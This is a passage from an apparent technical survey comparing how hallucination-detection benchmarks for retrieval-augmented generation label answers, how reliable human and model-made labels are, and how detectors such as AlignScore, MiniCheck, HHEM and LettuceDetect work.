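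In TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues' benchmark, human annotators label whole sentences instead of words as Supported, Contradicted, Not Mentioned or Supplementary. Supported and Supplementary sentences count as faithful, and the other two kinds as unfaithful. "Supplementary" seems to be for sentences that make no claim that needs support, which RAGTruth's annotators could leave unmarked.

### Creating the errors

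Human labelling is expensive, and natural answers contain relatively few errors. Several benchmarks avoid both problems by making wrong answers from correct ones.

For the question-answering part of *HaluEval*, ChatGPT received a question, the right answer and a supporting passage, and was asked to write a plausible but false answer. The prompt described four types of error: contradicting the passage, misunderstanding the question, answering at the wrong level of detail, and giving an answer that can't be inferred from the passage. ChatGPT wrote two candidates for each question and was then prompted to choose the better one, so that the error would be hard to spot.

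One of those four patterns, answering too generally, can include answers that the passage supports. If someone asks when the Forth Bridge opened, "in the nineteenth century" is too general to be a good answer, but a passage that gives the year supports it. HaluEval would still label it hallucinated, so some of the FAIL labels that HaluBench took from HaluEval may be wrong by HaluBench's own definition.

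HaluEval also has 5,000 ChatGPT replies to general requests, each labelled by three people. They looked for unverifiable, false or irrelevant content, using search engines where necessary, and the majority decided the label. They marked 19.5% of the replies as hallucinated. The replies had no retrieved context, so the labellers judged them against what is true in the world.

*HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025) converts older datasets into about 6,500 examples labelled faithful or hallucinated. For natural language inference, it labels entailment as faithful and both neutral and contradiction as hallucinated. A human-written summary counts as faithful when paired with its own document and as hallucinated when paired with an unrelated one. For question answering, it uses several methods, such as creating a hallucinated answer by replacing a number with another from the same passage.

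A summary of the wrong document is almost entirely unsupported, so a detector that catches it may still miss a single wrong date. The faithful labels also depend on the assumption that each document supports its own summary. One source is XSum, which pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and Maynez and colleagues found that unsupported material was common in the sample of these summaries they checked.

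Emery and colleagues also added ten irrelevant passages to the context of every faithful example. They added none to the hallucinated examples, because a passage might have accidentally supported a hallucinated answer. But the amount of irrelevant text now varies with the label, so a detector that does badly with cluttered contexts will make most of its extra errors on faithful answers.

In *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026), Kovács, He and colleagues inserted small errors into correct answers and labelled the errors character by character. Their benchmark has 74,285 new examples, half of them hallucinated, and covers source code, the output of programming tools, and documents with tables and headings. A language model proposed each change, and a program made it and recorded its exact position. In one example, the only unsupported text is the name of an invented function, `set_active_device`.

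Each span belongs to one of three categories: contradiction, unsupported addition, or fabricated reference, such as an invented function or section name. Thirteen subcategories describe the kind of detail affected, such as a number, date or identifier.

When the answer is code, Kovács and colleagues treat the user's request as part of the evidence, which HaluBench does not do. They count code that does something the user didn't ask for as an unsupported addition, even if it runs correctly.

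The authors reviewed all 2,038 examples in the code test set, with help from a language model, and kept 2,015. The labels for the other new sources rely on automatic checks.

### Judging sentences and claims

*RAGBench* (Friel, Belyi and Sanyal, 2024) uses a language model to label answers. It has about 100,000 examples from 12 datasets, on subjects from medical research to legal contracts. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku wrote most of the answers. To get a variety of labels, the prompt left out any instruction to stay within the context. GPT-4 then marked which sentences of each answer the context supported. An answer passes only if the context supports every sentence.

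On DelucionQA, a set of questions about a Jeep manual, GPT-4's verdicts on whole answers matched human labels 93% of the time. The labels don't record whether an unsupported sentence contradicts the context or just goes beyond it.

SciHal, a 2025 competition on scientific question answering, distinguishes claims that the references contradict from claims that they can't verify. The claims are taken from answers, and the references are abstracts of research articles. *From RAG to Reality* (Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov, 2025), written by the team that came fourth, describes how the organisers built the data. A language model falsified claims in about three quarters of the samples, and subject experts then labelled each claim as entailment, contradiction or unverifiable. For the harder cases, a third expert decided after reading the first two experts' reasons. Systems had to predict all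 three classes, so there was no official rule for reducing them to two.

The table compares all of these schemes, with HaluBench for reference.

| Benchmark | Unit | Classes | Source of the labels | Rule for two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluBench | Answer | PASS, FAIL | Mostly the answer's origin | Already two |
| RAGTruth | Words | Evident or subtle conflict, evident or subtle baseless information | Two annotators, sometimes a third review | Any span makes the answer hallucinated |
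| TRIVIA+ | Sentence | Supported, Supplementary, Contradicted, Not Mentioned | Majority of two to six annotators | First two faithful, last two unfaithful |
| HaluEval, question answering | Answer | Right, hallucinated | The instruction to ChatGPT | Already two |
| HalluMix | Answer | Faithful, hallucinated | Older human labels, or a deliberate mismatch | Neutral and contradiction both hallucinated |
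| RAGBench | Sentence | Supported, not supported | GPT-4 | Every sentence needs support |
| SciHal | Claim | Entailment, contradiction, unverifiable | Subject experts | None |
| Code, tool output and documents | Characters | Contradiction, unsupported addition, fabricated reference | The recorded edit, with review for the code test set | Any span makes the answer hallucinated |

### One answer under each scheme

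Suppose a model has the two passages about the Forth Bridge and gives this answer:

> John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed the Forth Bridge, which the Prince of Wales opened in March 1890.

The Prince of Wales detail, taken from Answer D, is true but absent from the retrieved text. The answer's second sentence only connects the other two. The next table shows the label each published rule would give this answer and a version whose first sentence ends at "1890". A real annotator might sometimes decide differently.

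| Scheme | Labels for the full answer | Full answer | Without the Prince of Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | One span of baseless information, flagged as possibly true | Hallucinated | Supported |
| RAGTruth, ignoring spans with that flag | No remaining spans | Supported | Supported |
| TRIVIA+ | Not Mentioned, Supplementary, Supported | Hallucinated | Supported |
| RAGBench | First sentence unsupported, third supported, second uncertain | Hallucinated | Depends on GPT-4 |
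| HalluMix | Neutral | Hallucinated | Probably supported |
| SciHal, with two classes merged | Date and designers entailed, ceremony unverifiable | Hallucinated | Supported |
| Code, tool output and documents | One span, "fabricated reference" or "unsupported addition" | Hallucinated | Supported |
| HaluEval, human-labelled replies | Nothing false, unverifiable or irrelevant | Supported | Supported |

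HaluEval's question-answering method is missing because it can't label an existing answer. It only generates new wrong answers, and this answer contains no false statement. The full answer would fail under HaluBench's instructions to detectors, as Answer D does.

The verdicts on the full answer differ over the Prince of Wales. Every scheme that tests strictly for support fails the answer, while a scheme that tests for truth passes it. RAGTruth can give either verdict, depending on whether a researcher uses the "implicit_true" flag. ("Supported" in the last row really means that the answer is acceptable.)

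The only possible problem in the shorter version is the connecting sentence, "That leaves the question of who designed it." Read literally, RAGBench's rule requires support for every sentence, and no passage supports this one. GPT-4 would probably accept it, but the rule as Friel and colleagues describe it doesn't make clear whether it should. TRIVIA+ has a label for such sentences. In SciHal, the sentence would probably not produce a claim, although Galimzianova and colleagues gave one of their models a prompt that appears to class filler as "unverifiable". If the labels were then merged into two classes, a harmless sentence would count as a hallucination.

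The category names can also mislead. Kovács and colleagues' prompt for detectors defines a fabricated reference as an entity or name "absent from the context", so the label also covers real people whom the context doesn't mention, such as the Prince of Wales.

### The same data with different labels

Studies that start from the same dataset do not always have the same two classes. The table shows how several recent papers prepared RAGTruth. All of them appear to count an answer as hallucinated if it has any annotated span, but they selected different sets of answers from the dataset. The last column gives the unsafe-F1 of a detector that flags every answer.

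*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used the test set for all three tasks. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) used only the question-answering task. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) used a sample of 300 hallucinated and 300 clean answers.

| Study | Answers | Hallucinated | Flag everything |
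|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues, full dataset | 17,790 | 43.1% | 0.60 |
| Liu, Xue and colleagues | 2,675 | 35.3% | 0.52 |
| Shen | 5,767 | 29.6% | 0.46 |
| *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity* | 600 | 50.0% | 0.67 |
| HaluBench's portion | 900 | 17.8% | 0.30 |

An unsafe-F1 of 0.5 "on RAGTruth" could therefore be well above or well below this baseline. The gap between the two question-answering samples, Shen's and HaluBench's, is especially large. HaluBench's portion apparently comes from the official test set, which Niu and colleagues describe as a random selection of questions. A random selection would rarely have a hallucination rate so far below the rate for the whole task.

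Some of the differences come from dropped answers. Liu, Xue and colleagues kept only the test answers that RAGTruth marks as "good" in quality, which removed 25 of 2,700. Shen's test set probably reflects the same filter, since it is also 25 answers short, at 875 instead of 900. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) kept all 5,934 answers in the whole question-answering task, while Shen has 167 fewer. Of those missing answers, 59 are from GPT-3.5 and only 5 are from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. This imbalance hardly changes the overall hallucination rate, but it could matter when comparing models, as Shen's study does.

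Liu, Xue and colleagues also gave the detectors a different standard from the one used to label the answers. Their prompt allows anything a reader could reasonably infer from the context, along with refusals and harmless introductory wording. RAGTruth's definition of subtle baseless information includes "inferred details", so a detector could follow the prompt correctly and still be marked wrong. One detector's recall fell from 71% to 42% on answers whose only labelled spans were subtle. The mismatch may explain part of the drop, though subtle errors are also harder to find.

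The same authors built two tests from FAVABench, a set of 460 general answers with human labels for factual errors. The first test covers contradictions of known facts, and the second covers fabricated or unverifiable claims. Answers with only fabrications are positives in the second test but are left out of the first, which therefore has 377 answers, 59% of them positive. With the same human annotations, the positive share would be 67% (307 of 460) if any error counted, or 49% if the first test had kept the answers with only fabrications as negatives.

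*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) keeps little of RAGTruth except the questions and passages. Newer models wrote new answers, and GPT-4o-mini labelled each one as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, with the help of reference answers. The scores exclude abstentions, whereas in the original RAGTruth, a reply that the passages don't answer the question would normally have no highlighted words and count as clean. The new labels also reflect agreement with a true answer more than support from the passages. Results on OpenHalDet's version of RAGTruth are therefore not comparable with results on the original dataset.

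Averages across datasets can hide differences of this kind. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports one average over RAGTruth and two parts of RAGBench, HotpotQA and DelucionQA, all scored at the level of whole answers. The RAGTruth labels come from words that people highlighted, while the RAGBench labels come from GPT-4's judgments of sentences. The paper's best model has AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.88 on the three datasets, but similar scores don't show that the labels mean the same thing.

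### Converting between schemes

Converting labels from fine units to coarse ones always loses information, because the original labels can't be recovered from the new ones. RAGTruth's spans show which sentences and answers contain a fault, but a label that marks a whole answer as hallucinated doesn't show which words were unsupported.

Converting sentence labels into token labels requires guessing. HalluRAG, the second dataset in Furumai and colleagues' study, has sentence labels from GPT-4o, but the researchers needed a label for each token. They marked every token in a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated and called the results "pseudo-labels". In the Forth Bridge answer, this would mark all 15 words of the first sentence as hallucinated, although the first seven are supported. A detector that correctly highlighted only the part about the ceremony would lose points.

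Of the benchmarks here, only SciHal has classes that match those of natural language inference one for one, and Galimzianova and colleagues mapped them directly. But the two may differ on where contradiction ends and absence of evidence begins. One example in their paper is the claim that all water sources are probably contaminated with antibiotics, for which the references discuss only engineered aquatic environments. The experts labeled it a contradiction. Under a strict reading of natural language inference it would be neutral, because evidence about some water sources doesn't rule out contamination in the rest.

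RAGTruth's four error types reduce to contradiction and absence of evidence if a researcher ignores severity, but severity can't be recovered from the merged labels. The errors in TRIVIA+ fit the same two classes, but its "Supplementary" label has no counterpart in natural language inference. Merging "Supplementary" with "Supported" still gives the correct label for the whole answer, but the merged labels don't show which sentences had evidence.

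The three categories for code, tool output and documents don't correspond exactly to conflict and baseless information. If a model replaces a real function with an invented one, the new name is absent from the evidence and also conflicts with the name that is there. HaluEval's patterns fit even less well, because misunderstanding a question and answering too generally don't describe how an answer relates to its evidence. Someone would have to reread the answers in RAGBench and HaluBench to separate claims that contradict the evidence from claims that are absent from it.

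These benchmarks can share at most a label for the whole answer, which fails if any part of it is unsupported. RAGTruth, TRIVIA+, RAGBench and the code benchmark can all provide this label, and so can SciHal if every claim in an answer is labelled. The results would be comparable only if the studies also treated true additions, missing values, refusals and connecting sentences the same way.

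## How far can the labels be trusted?

A benchmark with a clear labelling rule can still contain many wrong labels. Annotators overlook errors, and a language model that writes or judges hallucinations may not do what the researchers intended. Several studies from 2026 measured how common wrong labels are and how they affect detectors' scores.

### Hallucinations that annotators missed

RAGTruth's annotators agreed on most answers, but annotators also agree when they overlook the same error. They seem to have missed many. Blue Guardrails' public dataset RAGTruth++ (*ragtruth-plus-plus*) covers 408 answers and summaries from RAGTruth's test set. According to *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two annotators reviewed these texts independently, and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865, or from an average of about one for every five texts to about two per text.

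Yu and colleagues then relabelled 2,675 answers, nearly the whole test set, and named the result RAGTruth-Enhance. A language model first judged every answer, and the original label was kept if the model's judgment matched it. Otherwise, two of the authors reviewed the answer separately and discussed any disagreement. They reviewed 1,546 answers (58%) this way.

The new labels mark errors in 676 answers that originally had none. Yu and colleagues report 1.68 times as many hallucinated answers as before and 3.1 times as many hallucinated spans. Under the original labels, 35% of these answers were hallucinated, so the new share must be about 59%. The table gives an example of each common type of error among the 3,540 added spans.

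| Type | Share of added spans | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 39% | Turkey is the easiest place from which to enter Syria | Turkey is "a common route" to Syria |
| Numbers or logic | 25% | 100 people fell ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew | 100 passengers and 5 crew fell ill |
| Inference stated as fact | 18% | A fraternity would have to establish damages | It "cannot demonstrate actual financial harm" |
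| Prior knowledge | 8% | The plaintiff is "Joe Doe" | The plaintiff is "John Doe" |

The miscount and the wrong name are plain mistakes. The first example is more debatable, because a sensible reader might infer that an easy route is also common. Part of the increase probably comes from a stricter reading of the rule rather than closer attention.

RAGTruth-Enhance also can't correct an error that both the model and the original annotators missed. Yu and colleagues checked 70 of the 1,129 unchanged answers and report an accuracy above 98%, so they found at most one mistake. With such a small sample, the true error rate could be as high as 8%, or almost 90 answers.

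### What fuller labels do to scores

When a detector flags an error that the annotators missed, the benchmark counts the flag as a false alarm. Fuller labels therefore tend to raise precision. They can also lower recall, because they also add errors that the detector missed. Here is an invented example in which the detector flags 40 of 100 answers. The shares of hallucinated answers before and after relabelling are close to those in RAGTruth.

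| | Original labels | Fuller labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answers labelled hallucinated | 35 | 60 |
| Correct flags (of 40) | 28 | 37 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Unsafe-F1 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Unsafe-F1 for flagging everything | 0.52 | 0.75 |

The detector's F1 hardly changes, but it no longer beats flagging every answer. The detector raises few false alarms but misses many unsupported answers, the opposite of what the original labels suggested.

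Yu and colleagues don't report the same detectors' scores on the original labels, so the actual change is unknown, but their results on the new labels fit this pattern. Vectara's HHEM had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.61 on RAGTruth-Enhance. In the tests described earlier, it had a precision of 0.61 and a recall of 0.52 on HaluBench's portion of RAGTruth, which has the original labels. This comparison is loose, because RAGTruth-Enhance also includes summaries and descriptions of businesses, where hallucinations are more common.

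On RAGTruth++, none of HHEM's flags were false alarms, but it caught only 27% of the hallucinated answers. Its F1 on RAGTruth-Enhance was 0.72, slightly less than the score of about 0.74 that flagging everything would get.

Yu and colleagues built a detector that checks an answer claim by claim. It scored 0.85 on RAGTruth-Enhance, but they also made that dataset's labels. Its score of 0.78 on RAGTruth++, where HHEM scored 0.42, is therefore better evidence that it works.

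However, a change that raises a detector's score on one of the two relabelled datasets can lower it on the other. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the newer GLM-4.7, their detector's F1 rose to 0.89 on RAGTruth++ but fell to 0.80 on RAGTruth-Enhance. GLM-4.7 flagged more answers, and on RAGTruth-Enhance a third of its flags counted as false alarms. Some of those may be real errors that the annotators still missed.

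### Induced errors that are too easy to recognise

HaluEval and most of HaluBench rely on induced errors. Chen and colleagues tested whether these are a fair substitute for organic ones by comparing detectors on HaluEval and on two datasets with organic hallucinations, RAGTruth's question-answering task and their own benchmark, TRIVIA+.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model separately on each dataset and tested it on held-out answers from the same dataset. They also prompted an LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge the answers without any training. The last row of the table follows from the share of hallucinated answers in each test set.

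| | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector, unsafe-F1 | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| Trained detector, AUROC | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.777 |
| Untrained judge, unsafe-F1 | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| Untrained judge, AUROC | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.766 |
| Flag everything, unsafe-F1 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

After training, the detector was almost perfect on HaluEval but had an F1 of only about 0.67 on both RAGTruth and TRIVIA+. The RAGTruth score is the better result, because flagging every answer would get 0.30 there and 0.52 on TRIVIA+. The detector also did considerably better on RAGTruth by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of hallucinated answers. All of the trained detector's F1 scores are somewhat too high, because Chen and colleagues chose its threshold on the test set.

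HaluEval is easy for detectors that have learned from thousands of labelled examples what ChatGPT's deliberate mistakes look like. Without such training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judge, distinguished hallucinated from supported answers about as well on RAGTruth as on HaluEval, so HaluEval's errors aren't especially obvious to a model that reads the evidence.

Some of the answers that HaluEval labels "hallucinated" are probably supported but too general, and ChatGPT may sometimes have written a correct answer despite its instructions. A detector that checked only whether the evidence supports an answer would disagree with those labels. The trained detector agreed with 99.6% of all labels, so it must have learned, at least partly, to predict how an answer was produced.

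The datasets differ in size and context length as well as in induced errors. HaluEval has 20,000 answers and TRIVIA+ has 3,224, so the detector had far more examples to learn from in HaluEval. Contexts average 344 characters in HaluEval and 9,300 in TRIVIA+. Training on equal numbers of answers with contexts of similar length would give a better estimate of the effect of induced errors.

Chen and colleagues also mapped the examples in each dataset using the internal representations of a natural language inference model. HaluEval's hallucinations formed separate groups, while those in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ were mixed with the supported answers. Differences in size and length alone wouldn't obviously produce that result.

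### How people labelled TRIVIA+

Answers in TRIVIA+ are hard to check because the contexts can be as long as 94,000 characters. Chen and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark from questions and passages in five older datasets. They had a large commercial model answer the questions and kept those where its answer shared few words with the reference answer, because such answers are more likely to be wrong. They then had two smaller models answer the questions they had kept.

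Eighteen annotators went through two rounds of training. Afterwards, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, two annotators with 77% accuracy who agreed on a yes-or-no question would be right 92% of the time. The observed 89% is lower, which suggests that some sentences misled several annotators in the same way.

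For about a third of the data, two annotators labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more joined, and another two joined if there was still no clear majority. For the rest, Chen and colleagues first used a statistical model of agreement to identify and remove the least reliable annotators, then collected three labels for each sentence. They gave each sentence its majority label and each answer the label of its worst sentence.

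If errors are independent, a majority of three votes raises accuracy from 77% to about 87%. Removing the weakest annotators should have raised it further, but shared mistakes would have lowered it. The final labels could therefore easily be wrong for several per cent of sentences. Fleiss's kappa on items with three votes was 0.46, lower than the 0.60 that annotators reached on neutral pairs in the older natural language inference dataset.

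An example in the annotators' guidelines shows how strict the task was. An article quotes "Docter" on a fifth *Toy Story* film, and the answer attributes the remark to "Pete Docter, the Chief Creative Officer of Pixar". The expected label is Not Mentioned because the article doesn't give his position, though many readers would accept the answer.

Such cases are surprisingly rare in the results. The recall figures for the two types of hallucination imply that the test set has 197 answers labelled Contradicted and only 27 whose worst label is Not Mentioned. Most detectors caught a slightly smaller share of the Not Mentioned answers, but with only 27 examples the difference could be due to chance. TRIVIA+ has organic errors and careful labels, but like HaluBench it provides little evidence of how a detector handles true additions, such as the Prince of Wales in Answer D.

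### Long contexts

Every detector that Chen and colleagues compared by context length had a lower F1 when the context was longer than 5,000 characters. They describe the decline as sharp, but part of it occurs because fewer of the answers with long contexts are labelled hallucinated. In the dataset as a whole, the share is 40% for contexts under 1,000 characters and 28% for contexts over 5,000. That difference alone would lower F1 by about 0.09 for a detector with the same recall and false positive rate at every length.

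The untrained judge fell from 0.71 to 0.62, exactly the drop that the label shares would explain, so these figures don't show that long contexts made it less reliable. The trained detector fell from 0.73 to 0.50, which is more than the label shares can explain. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues had to drop the longest 16% of its training examples.

Another detector, ReDeEP, which analyses a language model's internal activity, ran out of memory on 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ answers, depending on the model's size. These answers received a default score of 0.5.

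### What happens when a model supplies the labels

Many researchers have a language model label their test data. To test how this affects results, Chen and colleagues scored the same detectors twice on TRIVIA+, once with human labels and once with labels from an LLM judge. The judge agreed with the human labels on 74.9% of answers. It appears to be the Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge from the earlier comparison, which had the same accuracy.

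| Detector | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, judge's labels | Unsafe-F1, human labels | Unsafe-F1, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, judge's prompt plus three examples | 0.738 | 0.930 | 0.692 | 0.929 |
| Claude, automatically improved prompt | 0.718 | 0.913 | 0.670 | 0.912 |
| Claude, comparing several answers (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.757 | 0.747 | 0.675 | 0.763 |
| Trained Mistral model | 0.727 | 0.685 | 0.663 | 0.708 |

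All four detectors have a higher F1 on the judge's labels, for two different reasons. The first two use the same model as the judge and nearly the same instructions, so they repeat its mistakes, and the test counts those mistakes as correct. Someone who saw only these scores would conclude that adding three examples to a prompt had nearly solved the problem.

When scored against the judge's labels instead of human labels, SelfCheckGPT and the Mistral model gained F1 but lost accuracy. The judge labels about 48% of answers as hallucinated, compared with 35% for people, and this higher rate raises the F1 for flagging every answer from 0.52 to 0.64. SelfCheckGPT used Claude, as the judge did, so sharing a model with the judge didn't by itself inflate accuracy in this test. Accuracy was inflated when a detector shared both the model and nearly the same prompt.

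Human labelling mistakes distorted the measured score less than random ones did. To imitate a poorly trained annotator, Chen and colleagues replaced some of the final labels with one person's dissenting votes until 15% were wrong. The judge's measured F1 was then 0.68, close to its true value of 0.69. When they instead flipped 15% of labels at random, it fell to 0.61. They suggest that people disagree mostly about difficult answers, where detectors make errors in both directions that partly cancel out, while random flips also mislabel easy answers that detectors get right.

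Training on noisy labels lowered the detector's F1 only slightly, from 0.66 to between 0.63 and 0.64, and chance may account for some of that drop. Random label flips produced the lowest F1 of all. Chen and colleagues' results therefore don't support the claim in their introduction that, unlike random errors, errors concentrated on particular answers do significant harm.

### When a judge applies a different criterion

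A model can also give wrong labels because it judges something other than what the researchers intended. Valjakka and colleagues studied this with the 900 answers mentioned earlier, which three small models gave to 300 general questions with short reference answers. They wanted the labels to show whether each answer was factually correct. One person, who could look facts up, labelled all the answers, and a second person independently labelled 300 of them.

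Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers using several prompts. They used one prompt to judge whether each answer was supported, with the reference answer as the only evidence, and another to judge whether it was correct, with true additions explicitly allowed.

The table shows how closely the two strongest judges agree with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, which uses the same scale as Fleiss's kappa.

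| Model that wrote the answers | GPT-5.4, support prompt | GPT-5.4, correctness prompt | Claude Opus 4.7, support prompt | Claude Opus 4.7, correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.306 | 0.779 | 0.712 | 0.764 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.240 | 0.766 | 0.740 | 0.764 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.021 | 0.619 | 0.693 | 0.706 |

With the support prompt, GPT-5.4's labels for the Mistral answers agreed with the human labels barely more often than expected by chance. It marked 381 of the 499 correct answers as hallucinated and missed only 4 of the 401 incorrect ones. Claude Opus 4.7, with the same prompt, marked 84 correct answers as hallucinated. With the correctness prompt, GPT-5.4 marked 76 correct answers as hallucinated and Claude marked 54.

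The correctness prompt was also longer and more structured than the support prompt, so Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short version of the first and a structured version of the second, and tested all four with GPT-5-mini. The two correctness prompts had kappas of 0.71 and 0.74. The original support prompt had a kappa of 0.41, and adding structure lowered it to 0.31. The correctness prompts' higher agreement therefore came from the criterion rather than from their length or structure.

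They also removed the extra details from a set of answers and judged them again with the support prompt. The false positive rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, so details missing from the reference caused more than half of the false positives. The rest may have come from differences in wording or from extra details that remained after the edit. Of the correct answers, 45 changed from hallucinated to acceptable and 4 changed the other way. Together with the drop in the rate, these counts imply that the test included about 138 correct answers.

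A better prompt didn't help every judge. All seven judges passed a check with six simple cases, including a true addition, but Llama 3 8B with the correctness prompt then missed 117 of 153 hallucinated answers by Mistral.

### What carries over to retrieval

Valjakka and colleagues exclude RAG from their main claim because support is often what RAG researchers want to measure. If support is the target, most of GPT-5.4's 381 "false positives" may be correct labels. Switching to the correctness prompt would then be a mistake, because a judge would pass Answer D. The size of the effect also doesn't carry over to RAG, because a reference answer of a few words leaves out almost all the details in an answer, while several retrieved passages will support many more of them.

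The two judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, received the same definition of a hallucination but applied it very differently. Claude agreed more closely with the human correctness labels, perhaps because it accepted true additions that the prompt told it to reject. In a RAG benchmark, that leniency would produce false negatives, the opposite of the problem in this study. Nobody labelled the 900 answers for support, so it is unknown whether this would happen with long retrieved contexts.

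Answer length probably affects label reliability in RAG too. With the correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the human annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. This is consistent with the rule that one bad claim makes a whole answer fail, since longer answers usually contain more claims.

### The case for model labels

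An obvious reply is that human labels have errors as well. The main human labels in Valjakka and colleagues' study came from one person, and the second annotator disagreed on 29 of the 300 answers they both labelled. RAGTruth's annotators missed hundreds of errors, and Yu and colleagues used a model to find many of them. Even in TRIVIA+, a trained annotator working alone was right 77% of the time, not much better than the 74.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. (The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the annotators labelled sentences and the model labelled whole answers.)

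The other argument for model labels is that paying up to six people to read the same long document is expensive. Chen and colleagues accept model labels as a practical alternative. For comparison, Yu and colleagues spent $27.93 to run their detector on all 2,675 answers in RAGTruth-Enhance, about one cent per answer.

These are good reasons to use models to label large datasets or to find errors for people to review, but weaker reasons to let a model decide the final labels in a test set. More annotators can correct one person's lapses, but a model that misreads the criterion will mostly repeat the mistake when asked again. A detector that misreads it the same way will also score higher than it should, as the two near-copies of the judge did on TRIVIA+.

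*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes FaithJudge, a compromise between human and automatic judging. Before judging a new answer, a model is given several other human-labelled answers based on the same source text. Its verdicts were notably closer to human judgments than those of existing automatic methods, and it needed no extra training. Each new document still needs some human labels first, so the method saves the most work when many models answer questions about the same documents.

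## How do the detectors work?

Detectors differ mainly in what they compare and in what they learned from labelled examples. A detector trained on a dataset learns that dataset's labelling rule, along with any mistakes in the labels. A prompted model without such training applies the standard described in its prompt, or its interpretation of that standard.

### Entailment models and fact-checkers

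The most direct method is natural language inference. A program splits the context into chunks and the answer into sentences, and a model estimates the probability that a given chunk supports a given sentence. AlignScore, a detector from 2023, works this way, using chunks of about 350 tokens, according to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024). For an answer with *n* sentences *s*ᵢ and a context with chunks *d*ⱼ,

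score = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxⱼ P(*d*ⱼ supports *s*ᵢ)

AlignScore therefore gives each sentence the score from its best chunk, then averages the sentence scores. A supported sentence may get a low score if its evidence is split between chunks. For example, "The bridge that Fowler and Baker designed opened in 1890" follows from the two Forth Bridge passages together but from neither alone. Averaging can also hide an error. Three sentences that score 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05 average 0.65, which passes at a threshold of 0.5.

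AlignScore's model was trained on seven kinds of task, including inference, paraphrase and question answering. Some of its training data labels contradiction and neutral separately, but the score uses only the probability of support.

Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) argue in *MiniCheck* that detectors of this kind often overlook one of several facts in a sentence. In their example, an expert in an interview accepts that airlines can't control the weather but blames them for labour problems. A summary saying that experts disagree with the airlines about both is right about the labour problems but wrong about the weather.

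Tang and colleagues used language models to generate training examples that require closer reading. GPT-3.5 split a claim into separate facts, and GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact that support it only in combination. For the fact that the Forth Bridge opened in 1890, the sentences might be "The Forth Bridge opened in the year Idaho became a state" and "Idaho became a state in 1890". GPT-4 then wrote one document that supported the claim by including both sentences, and others that usually didn't support it because each left one out. In another procedure, the researchers deleted sentences from real documents and checked which facts the remaining text still supported.

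This produced about 14,000 examples. For two of their three models, Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from an older inference dataset, whose "contradiction" and "neutral" labels they merged into "unsupported". Unsupported claims in the generated data mostly lack a piece of evidence, so MiniCheck probably learned more from that data about missing evidence than about contradiction. The 770-million-parameter version matched GPT-4's accuracy in 2024 at about 1/400 of the cost.

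MiniCheck also accepts a sentence only if a single document supports it, unless the user joins the documents first. In *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System*, Yang and Huang (2026) try to handle scattered evidence by giving a small classifier information about how the retrieved passages relate to each other.

Vectara's HHEM can score a whole answer at once. Its open version uses FLAN-T5-base, a small language model, according to Hugging Face's *HHEM-2.1-Open (ONNX)*. Scores run from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (fully supported). In its own tests, Vectara treated any score up to 0.5 as a hallucination.

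Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* gives the example of a summary that names the director and writers of the film *Boyhood*, whom the source passage doesn't mention. The first version of HHEM scored the summary 0.98, and version 2.1 scored it 0.26. Richard Linklater did direct the film, so part of the addition is true, like the Prince of Wales in Answer D. Version 2.1 took 0.6 seconds to check a 4,096-token context on a consumer graphics card, while RAGAS, which had GPT-4 check a list of claims, could take 35 seconds.

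Vectara keeps most of HHEM's training data confidential, but *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* discloses that the open version was trained on RAGTruth's training set. That may help explain why HHEM did so much better on HaluBench's portion of RAGTruth than on FinanceBench.

### Token classifiers

*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) trains ModernBERT, a language model that reads text in both directions instead of generating it, to estimate the probability that each token of an answer is unsupported. The model receives the context, question and answer as one sequence of up to 4,096 tokens. The program then flags answer tokens with a probability above 0.5 and merges neighbouring ones into spans. It classifies the whole answer as hallucinated if it finds at least one span.

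A token classifier learns from annotated examples to mark the specific words in an answer that the source passage doesn't support. In one RAGTruth example, the passage explains that the third quartile splits off the "lowest 75% (or highest 25%) of data", but the answer has "the highest 75%". The annotators marked only the words "highest 75%". Kovács and Recski merged RAGTruth's four error types into one, so their model's output doesn't distinguish claims that contradict the passage from claims that are absent from it.

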